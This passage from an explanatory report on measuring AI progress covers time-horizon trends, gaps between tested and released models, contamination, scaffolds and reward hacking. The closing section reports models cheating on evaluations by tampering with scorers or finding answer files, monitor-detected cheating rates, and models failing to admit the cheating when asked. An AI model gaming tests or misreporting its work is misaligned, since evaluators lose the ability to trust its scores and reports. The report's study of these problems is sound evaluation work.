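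Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures: Epoch's index, time horizons and mathematics. Across these three, the best fit came from separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the study is stronger evidence that progress sped up than it is for any particular growth rate.

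A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, so they showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that Epoch AI thinks developers have not trained for. But the data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the trend.

The three positive results are less independent than they look, because they involve many of the same models and all three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI also knew when reasoning models had appeared before it proposed a curve that splits the data by model type. Reasoning arrived alongside other changes, including the use of more computing power when answering and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earned a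 reward. The study shows that the speed-up coincided with this group of changes, but it doesn't show which of them caused it.

### A possible second speed-up at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the finding and adds that METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup.

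Public scores allow a rough check on the pace. Anthropic's best model on Epoch AI's index scored 126.5 at the start of March 2024 (Claude 3 Opus), 146.9 at the end of September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 162.5 in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5). The score rose by 13 points a year in the first period and 22 in the second, or about 1.7 times as fast, which is well inside METR's interval. Some of the speed-up was Anthropic catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 was about five points below the trend for the best models from all companies and Fable 5 was on it.

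Outsiders can confirm from public data that Anthropic's models improved faster, but they have to rely on METR's explanation of why. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help competitors. METR also says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

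### Doubling times

METR and AISI express progress as a doubling time, the number of months it takes for the difficulty of the tasks models can handle to double. METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months, which means they grow about 3.3-fold a year (2^(12/7)). In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Over two years, time horizons would grow 11-fold at the old rate and 100-fold at the new one.

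AISI also shortened its estimated doubling time for cyber ability, from eight months to 4.7. This raises estimated yearly growth from 2.8 times to 5.9 times, and later models exceeded even the faster trend. AISI and METR built their tasks separately, so their agreement is better evidence of a speed-up than either estimate alone. But both organisations mainly test computer work that software can score, so their agreement is weak evidence about other fields.

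METR's faster rate was visible before November. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 revision of METR's suite, calculated growth of about ten times a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's November estimate does not yet show this slowdown.

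The best public models in METR's November report had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. This is below the trend from the old suite, which put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from there, the best models would have reached about 70 hours by late November. The 12-hour estimate had a wide confidence interval and may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder for AI than older tasks that take people equally long.

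The same difficulty applies to forecasts. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, but METR had changed the suite in the meantime, so it is hard to say whether Cotra's January or March view was right.

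### Why coding and mathematics dominate the evidence

Most of these trends come from programming, mathematics and hacking, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Developers can use that check as a reward in reinforcement learning, so models probably improve faster in these fields. Testers can use it to score results automatically, so they also measure performance better in these fields. METR makes about a thousand runs to evaluate one model, which would be impractical if an expert had to judge each one.

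A chart of fast progress on checkable tasks does little to show whether models are weaker at other work or whether data on that work is missing. Testers have to score other kinds of work to find out, and the few attempts so far suggest that models are weaker there. METR once had people judge agents' output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, and the agents did substantially worse. Newsroom America reported that, in the November update, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

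Models may still be improving at tasks they do less well. METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But a few verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the limits of AI benchmarks, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

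### Noise, human times and the shape of the curve

METR's time-horizon chart has become one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that many who repost it take it to mean AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, so critics have examined it closely.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the chart is too noisy to compare versions. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. This is a sound objection to using the chart to compare two neighbouring models. The critique accepts that the noise affects the long-run trend less, because errors on individual models partly cancel out over many releases.

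Errors in the human times mostly shift all the horizons together and have little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error as large as the normal variation between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have hired stronger people for its harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an average professional and distort the trend as well as the horizons. This possible bias is untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check it.

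Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. This could also create a false speed-up on the chart, because models that reach this range should cross it quickly. But difficulty rises fairly steadily beyond 30 minutes, so this can't explain rapid growth among models with horizons of several hours.

METR has also had to defend its choice of an exponential curve. In its original study, which covered models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because tiny differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. That is a fair reason not to forecast a ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is none. Epoch AI's later test found that horizons had recently grown faster than a single exponential,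 rather than slowing.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

The most damaging criticism is that the measurements, even if correct, do not describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses new figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. It compares the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time in those figures with the length implied by the benchmark trend. The trend figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, the ratios were 111 and 114.

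METR had largely agreed with this kind of objection before Naam's article. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of a professional's normal work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real jobs involve other people and vague goals. Agents do worse on messier tasks. The human times also come from contractors who are new to each task and take longer than an employee who knows the project. In its defence, METR says time horizons have also grown exponentially in other fields, although from different starting levels.

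Naam's ratios are based on horizons that forecasters extrapolated from models' scores on Epoch's index, so they don't test METR's measurements directly. Some of the error may come from converting the scores to horizons.

A constant gap would delay the trend without changing its slope. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, the time horizon on real work would reach today's benchmark level in about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. A growing gap would seriously undermine forecasts that use METR's doubling time to predict when AI can do a job. The evidence covers only four months at one company, though, and its staff may give harder tasks to better models.

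## When the version tested is not the version in use

A test result applies to one checkpoint running with particular settings, but people usually remember it by the model's name. That name can mislead them if testers evaluated an early checkpoint and the developer released a different one, if a developer sent a leaderboard a variant that customers never receive, or if a company changed a service without renaming it.

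### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

In December 2024 OpenAI invited ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests abstract reasoning with visual puzzles, to evaluate its reasoning model o3 before release. The test was ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of the puzzles on which DeepSeek V4 Pro later did badly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that the model solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished tasks with six samples (separate tries) per task, and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

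OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the non-profit repeated the test for ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Model | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% |
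| Released o3, April 2025 | High effort | No valid score |

The 23-point gap between the preview's lower score and the released model's score at medium effort is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At medium effort, the released model returned no answer to seven tasks, which ARC Prize marked wrong. Answering all seven correctly would have raised its score only to 60%.

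Results at the high setting are harder to interpret because the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, and those tended to be the easier ones. It got 82% of the 37 right, but depending on the other 63, its full score could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%. The test therefore doesn't show whether the released o3 could have matched the preview with enough effort.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview ARC Prize had tested. The released model could process images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and it had less computing power available for each question. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, but had not trained the released model on them directly. ARC Prize never tested a preview without that training, so outsiders cannot tell how much each difference contributed to the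 fall in score.

The cost of the December runs is also uncertain, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted the original estimate for the six-sample setting, $6,677 for 400 public tasks, or about $17 each. A few months later *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) put the cost per unpublished task at $200 with six samples and $20,000 with 1,024. ARC Prize now gives $26 and $4,560, based on the price of a later model, o3-pro. The token counts, 33.5 million for the smaller run and 5.7 billion for the larger, are a better record of the runs than these prices.

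The December result was good evidence of what OpenAI could achieve with an internal model and a great deal of computing power. It was also a fair indication of later progress, as the best score on ARC-AGI-1 has since reached 99%, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page. But it overstated the abilities of the o3 that customers could use in April 2025. Tests can also understate the abilities of the model in use, as when AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview used a weaker checkpoint than the one Anthropic's partners received.

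### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. LMArena turns the votes into ratings with a formula much like CAISI's, except that a model's opponent is another model instead of a task.

On 5 April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put the model in second place. The same sentence attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", but the weights Meta released were from a different version. Meta had disclosed the difference, though in words that a reader could easily miss.

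LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the variant's contests. In them, the variant gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena adjusted statistically for length and formatting, the variant dropped from second place to fifth. LMArena also tested the version that people could download, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Many models on the leaderboard have nearly equal ratings, so a drop of 30 places can exaggerate the difference in quality. On Epoch AI's index, which uses benchmarks instead of votes, the released Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at launch.

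In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the variant to please human voters, and promised to update its own policies. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that Meta had trained on test sets and attributed the uneven quality users saw to services that had not yet set up the models properly. That may explain some early complaints, but not why Meta submitted a different model. Yann LeCun, then leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

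### Picking the best of many variants

Meta had tried many variants before it chose one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million LMArena contests between 243 models from 42 providers. It sampled contests from January to March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased Meta models and 10 unreleased Google models on the main leaderboard. Another 16 on LMArena's vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. A provider could test variants privately and publish only its preferred variant's score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and began the study because it suspected that LMArena showed Cohere's model to voters too rarely.

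Publishing only the best score inflates the reported rating, even if every variant is equally good. Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1300, and the votes measure each copy's rating with a standard error of 10 points. The highest-scoring copy will score about 1320 on average, because the highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean.

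Now suppose the variants differ, and their true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best observed score will be about 28 points above the average, and only half of that advantage will be real. If LMArena keeps collecting votes on the winning variant, the variant's rating should fall from about 1328 to about 1314.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of about ±20. Four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

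LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores did not really differ. The objection is correct but does not answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose between the two scores benefits from this kind of noise.

LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants added about 50 points to the best score, although a summary box in their paper gives about 100 points for only 10 variants. LMArena pointed out that the result depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had set themselves. It estimated the real bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

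An 11-point bias from 50 identical variants implies a standard error of about 5 points for each variant, half the figure in the example above. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many votes each variant receives and how much the variants differ. New votes remove the effect of luck, but they don't help when the leaderboard rates a model that customers don't have, which is what caused the fall from second place to 32nd.

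LMArena also denied that its policy was secret or favoured large companies. It said it had published its rules in March 2024, that any provider could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

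Private testing also gives developers prompts from real users, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues drew 70% of a model's fine-tuning data from LMArena, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes.

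### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Hosted services can also change after release. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The comparison was possible because OpenAI kept dated snapshots of both models available through its API.

In the best-known test, the models were told to think step by step and decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half were prime and half were composite. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average response shrank from 638 characters to about 4, because the June version usually skipped the reasoning and gave only its answer. It called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, so it was bound to score about 50%.

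The study's first version used only prime numbers, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's score on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took this to mean that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the drop showed a change in behaviour, not in ability. Developers build most of a model's abilities in a long first stage of training that they don't repeat, but they adjust its behaviour often and cheaply afterwards.

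To test their explanation, Narayanan and Kapoor gave the models 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30. The March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always answered "composite". Even when the March version listed the factors it needed to check, it did not do the divisions. Both versions were guessing, and the March version scored higher on a test made up only of primes because its usual guess was "prime".

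The March version still did much better when Chen and colleagues added composites, probably because theirs were easier. More than half of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are even, and the March version could recognise numbers divisible by 2 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately left such numbers out.

In a second mathematics test, Chen and colleagues asked the models to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1, as with 13, which becomes 1² + 3² = 10 and then 1. With a step-by-step prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without one, it rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it had mostly stopped following the instruction to work through the problem.

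Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right that the study did not show a loss of ability. But as they acknowledged, the effect was much the same for a customer whose software depended on that prompt. Code tests had a similar problem, because the June version often added text around its programs that stopped them from running directly, even if the code was correct.

Such large changes may be unusual. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT with monthly and daily tests drawn from 21 benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues say most of the changes it found were smaller than 5%. In July 2023, OpenAI staff conceded that performance might have worsened on some tasks even though most measures had improved, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's reprint of the Scientific American article.

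### Faults and new defaults since 2025

A service can get worse even if the model's weights stay the same. In August 2025 users complained about Claude's answers, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run the model. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token.

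The first fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages often went to the same servers, so some users had a much worse experience than others. On Amazon's cloud service, the fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

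Anthropic admitted that its own evaluations had missed the decline, possibly because the effect on scores was small. If a misdirected request were 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, a benchmark score would fall by about 3 points in the worst hour and by less than 0.2 points in early August. On a test of a few hundred questions, even the larger drop could look like random variation.

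Complaints returned in 2026, this time because of changes to Claude Code itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three of them:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce long waits. It reversed the change on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. A bug deleted it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful until Anthropic fixed the problem on 10 April.
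- On 16 April it told the model to keep its text short. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

None of these changes affected the API. A tester who ran Opus 4.6 through the API in March would have found nothing wrong, while a programmer using the same model in Claude Code could rightly complain that it had become worse. Anthropic says that it never deliberately lowers quality, and both accounts are detailed enough to be credible. But both come from the developer, and outsiders can't see the logs needed to check them.

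Some substitutions are deliberate and public. From 14 September 2026, DeepSeek answered requests for V4 Pro with the smaller V4.1 Flash, according to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026). DeepSeek said V4.1 Flash did better on the company's own tests, and charged less for it. But anyone who tested "deepseek-v4-pro" through DeepSeek's API after that date would have been measuring V4.1 Flash. Testers who had saved V4 Pro's weights could still run the original.

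### What a tester should record

When GPT-4's changes were in the news, Willison (2023) thought the biggest story might be OpenAI's lack of release notes. Outsiders still depend on developers to announce changes, but a good record makes it much easier to tell later which model a result describes. It needs at least four things:

- The exact version identifier, such as a dated snapshot, because a general name may later point to a different model. For downloadable weights, a checksum (a short code calculated from the file) can confirm that two testers used the same one.
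- The date of the test and the service the tester used. Sonnet 4 in late August 2025 was less reliable through Anthropic's own API than through Amazon's.
- The settings, including the prompt, reasoning effort, number of attempts, token budget and scaffold. Testers should write down default settings too, since Claude Code's default effort changed twice in five weeks.
- A statement from the developer of how the released model differs from the one tested. The differences that OpenAI confirmed for o3 are a good example, because they covered training data and computing power as well as the model itself.

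Publishing the individual answers also helps. Chen and colleagues released their prompts and the models' responses, which let Narayanan and Kapoor find the flaw in the prime-number test within days.

If testers still have access after launch, they can also repeat part of the test on the released model. A hundred tasks were enough to reveal a drop in score as large as o3's, but confirming a drop of only a few points would take far more.

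## Experiments on whether a higher score means greater ability

A tester can misread a score even when they know exactly which model produced it. A new version may score higher than the old one because the tester gave it a better prompt or more tokens, because its training data included the answers, or because it cheated. It may also have detected that it was being tested and acted differently. Testers can check for most of these causes by changing one thing at a time.

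### Better elicitation

In an invented example, an old model scores 40% on a test with the tester's old setup. A year later the tester has a better scaffold and a larger token budget, and a new model scores 60%. The tester reruns the old model with the new setup, and it scores 52%. Twelve points of the 20-point gain therefore come from the setup and only eight from the new model.

Even this split can mislead, because the tester hasn't run the new model with the old setup. Suppose it would have scored 43%. The new setup then adds 12 points to the old model's score and 17 to the new model's, so the new model leads by 3 points with the old setup and 8 with the new. Both leads are real, but the new model is better mainly at using what the new setup provides, and a tester needs all four scores to see this.

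Newer models seem to make better use of large token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments that AISI and the security firm Irregular ran on models released up to November 2025. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the newest models gained more than older ones. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. An average attempt at the 50-million limit cost around $10.

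The same pattern appears on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues followed five models up to 100 million tokens, where three were still making progress. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would probably have made Sonnet 4.5 look closer to its successors than it was.

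This happens because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which only newer models have a chance of solving. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete hacking tasks that take people about 2 hours with 80% reliability, and with 50 million this rose to tasks of about 14 hours. AISI also found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. It had earlier estimated that cyber ability doubles every 4.7 months, and the steeper trend would shorten that to about 2.9 months.

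A fixed budget can therefore hide progress as well as exaggerate it. AISI has still kept the 2.5-million limit for its time horizons, because without the limit the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

Larger budgets don't help equally on all tasks. McFadyen and colleagues tested three successive versions of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 on five benchmarks outside hacking, and compared scores at a typical published budget with scores at a larger one.

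| Benchmark | Type of task | Change in token budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

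Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because their usual token budgets were already large. HealthBench scores also barely changed, even with a budget 600 times larger. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers raised their scores by 25 points when the software showed whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it did not.

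All six models had the same scaffold, prompts and budgets, and the later versions still solved a larger share of the tasks on every benchmark. Better elicitation therefore can't account for all of the progress between versions. But AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

A prompt can affect a score as much as a budget can. In CAISI's July tests, a prompt from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, raised the model's mathematics scores by 5–10%. The prompt contains no mathematics, only instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. It may have led the model to work more carefully, or it may just have made the final answers easier for the scoring software to find, in which case the increase would have nothing to do with mathematical ability.

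### Scaffolds and SWE-Bench Verified

Results on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real software that models try to fix, show how much a scaffold can change a score. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with different scaffolds. The model solved 264 problems (52.8%) with the deliberately minimal mini-SWE-agent and 316 (63.2%) with a fuller scaffold that had more tools. Anthropic reported 63.7% with its own scaffold. These results come from different sources, so other settings may have differed too.

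*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects many such cases ("harness" is another word for scaffold). It cites reports that changing only the scaffold changed SWE-Bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. It argues that on long tasks the scaffold often affects the result more than the choice between leading models does. If so, a leaderboard that lets every developer use its own scaffold is weak evidence of which model is better.

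More recent experiments make that claim look too strong. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on 53 programming tasks, and both solved 75.5% with the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. With their developers' own scaffolds, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.6% and Opus 5 solved 69.8%. With so few tasks, those drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the developers' scaffolds helped. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models with downloadable weights in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and found that the scaffold mainly changed how many tokens the models used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

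Recent models may need less help from a scaffold than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but an unsuitable scaffold can still greatly lower a score. Zhang and colleagues cite a drop in Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% when testers replaced a programming scaffold with a general-purpose one.

Holding the scaffold fixed is not always fair either, because developers can train a model to use a particular one. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model fine-tuned for the SWE-agent scaffold, on a different kind of coding task. The fine-tuned model beat the original when both used the scaffold but not when neither did, so its advantage on that task depended on the scaffold.

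### Contamination

OpenAI assembled SWE-Bench Verified in 2024 from an older set of problems, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of them and kept 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other AI developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, contamination and faulty tests. Contamination is possible because the problems come from public software projects, so the programmers' fixes are online, where AI developers collect training data.

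To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem and try to draw out details they could know only from training. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks from GPT-5.

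That experiment shows that the models had seen some answers, but not how many points this added. Another of OpenAI's findings gives a rough idea. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible because their tests checked for details that the problem descriptions never mentioned. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a feature from a later version of the software. If it solved all 31 from memory, that added about six points to its score, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

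The faulty tests also limit the highest score a model can reach without inside knowledge. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests accepted only a function with a particular name, even though any name would have worked. If those 82 problems can't be solved without inside knowledge, a model that lacks it could score at most about 84%. Progress would then slow near that level however good the models became, and a model that remembered the fixes would have an advantage on the problems that still separated the leading models.

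OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it had found less contamination, but later withdrew that advice. The best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some are too strict, while others are so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass. Both flaws distort comparisons between versions, but in opposite directions.

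Some testers have retired SWE-Bench Verified, but CAISI still used it in July 2026, alongside its private test, PortBench. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both trailed Opus 4.6 by more on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified. The two models may have trained on the public answers to SWE-Bench Verified, or they may be good at repairing programs but poor at translating them into another language.

A cleaner experiment tests an old model and its successor on both public questions and new ones of the same kind. In another invented example, the old model scores 70% on the public questions and 68% on the new ones, and its successor scores 85% and 74%. The successor gains 15 points on the public questions but only 6 on the new ones, so contamination may account for the other 9. The new questions needn't be exactly as hard as the public ones, because any extra difficulty should lower both models' scores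 by similar amounts.

Liu and colleagues used new questions in this way when they compared Japan's 2019 and 2025 medical exams, and they found no sign that memorised answers had raised the scores. This doesn't conflict with OpenAI's result, because a model can answer a textbook question from general knowledge, but nobody can deduce the arbitrary name that a faulty software test requires. Contamination therefore has to be checked separately for each benchmark.

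### Cheating on the task

A model can also pass a test without doing the task, for example by finding the answer file or tampering with the program that keeps score. Researchers call this reward hacking. Its effect on a score is easy to write down:

s = a + (1 − a) × c × (1 − d)

Here s is the measured score and a is the share of tasks the model would solve honestly. On the remaining tasks, c is the chance that it cheats its way to a pass, and d is the chance that the tester catches it. Suppose a model would solve 50% of tasks honestly, cheats successfully on 20% of the rest, and gets caught half the time. It scores 55%. Suppose its successor would also solve 50% honestly, but cheats successfully on 40% of the rest and gets caught only a quarter of the time. It scores 65%, and the ten-point gain comes entirely from cheating more successfully and being caught less often.

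Testers who catch a model cheating still have to decide how to score the attempt. The results depended mostly on this decision when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same scaffold, and calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
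| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, an increase that large would take more than 16 months. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this may underrate a model that could have done some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures reliable. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

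Cheating did not rise or fall steadily across successive versions. AISI used an AI monitor to look for attempts to cheat in its hacking tests, where a model may attack only the systems within a set scope. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports rates over 475 runs per model of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, so the differences between models from the same company could be due to chance.

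These figures count attempts, many of which may have failed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that staff read transcripts by hand before the institute publishes capability results and that, as far as the institute knows, they have not missed a successful cheat. It also describes its rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. When asked, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

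Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company in December 2026, found much larger differences between developers. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary work tasks. The scenarios are private so that models can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. The table shows eight of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

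| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

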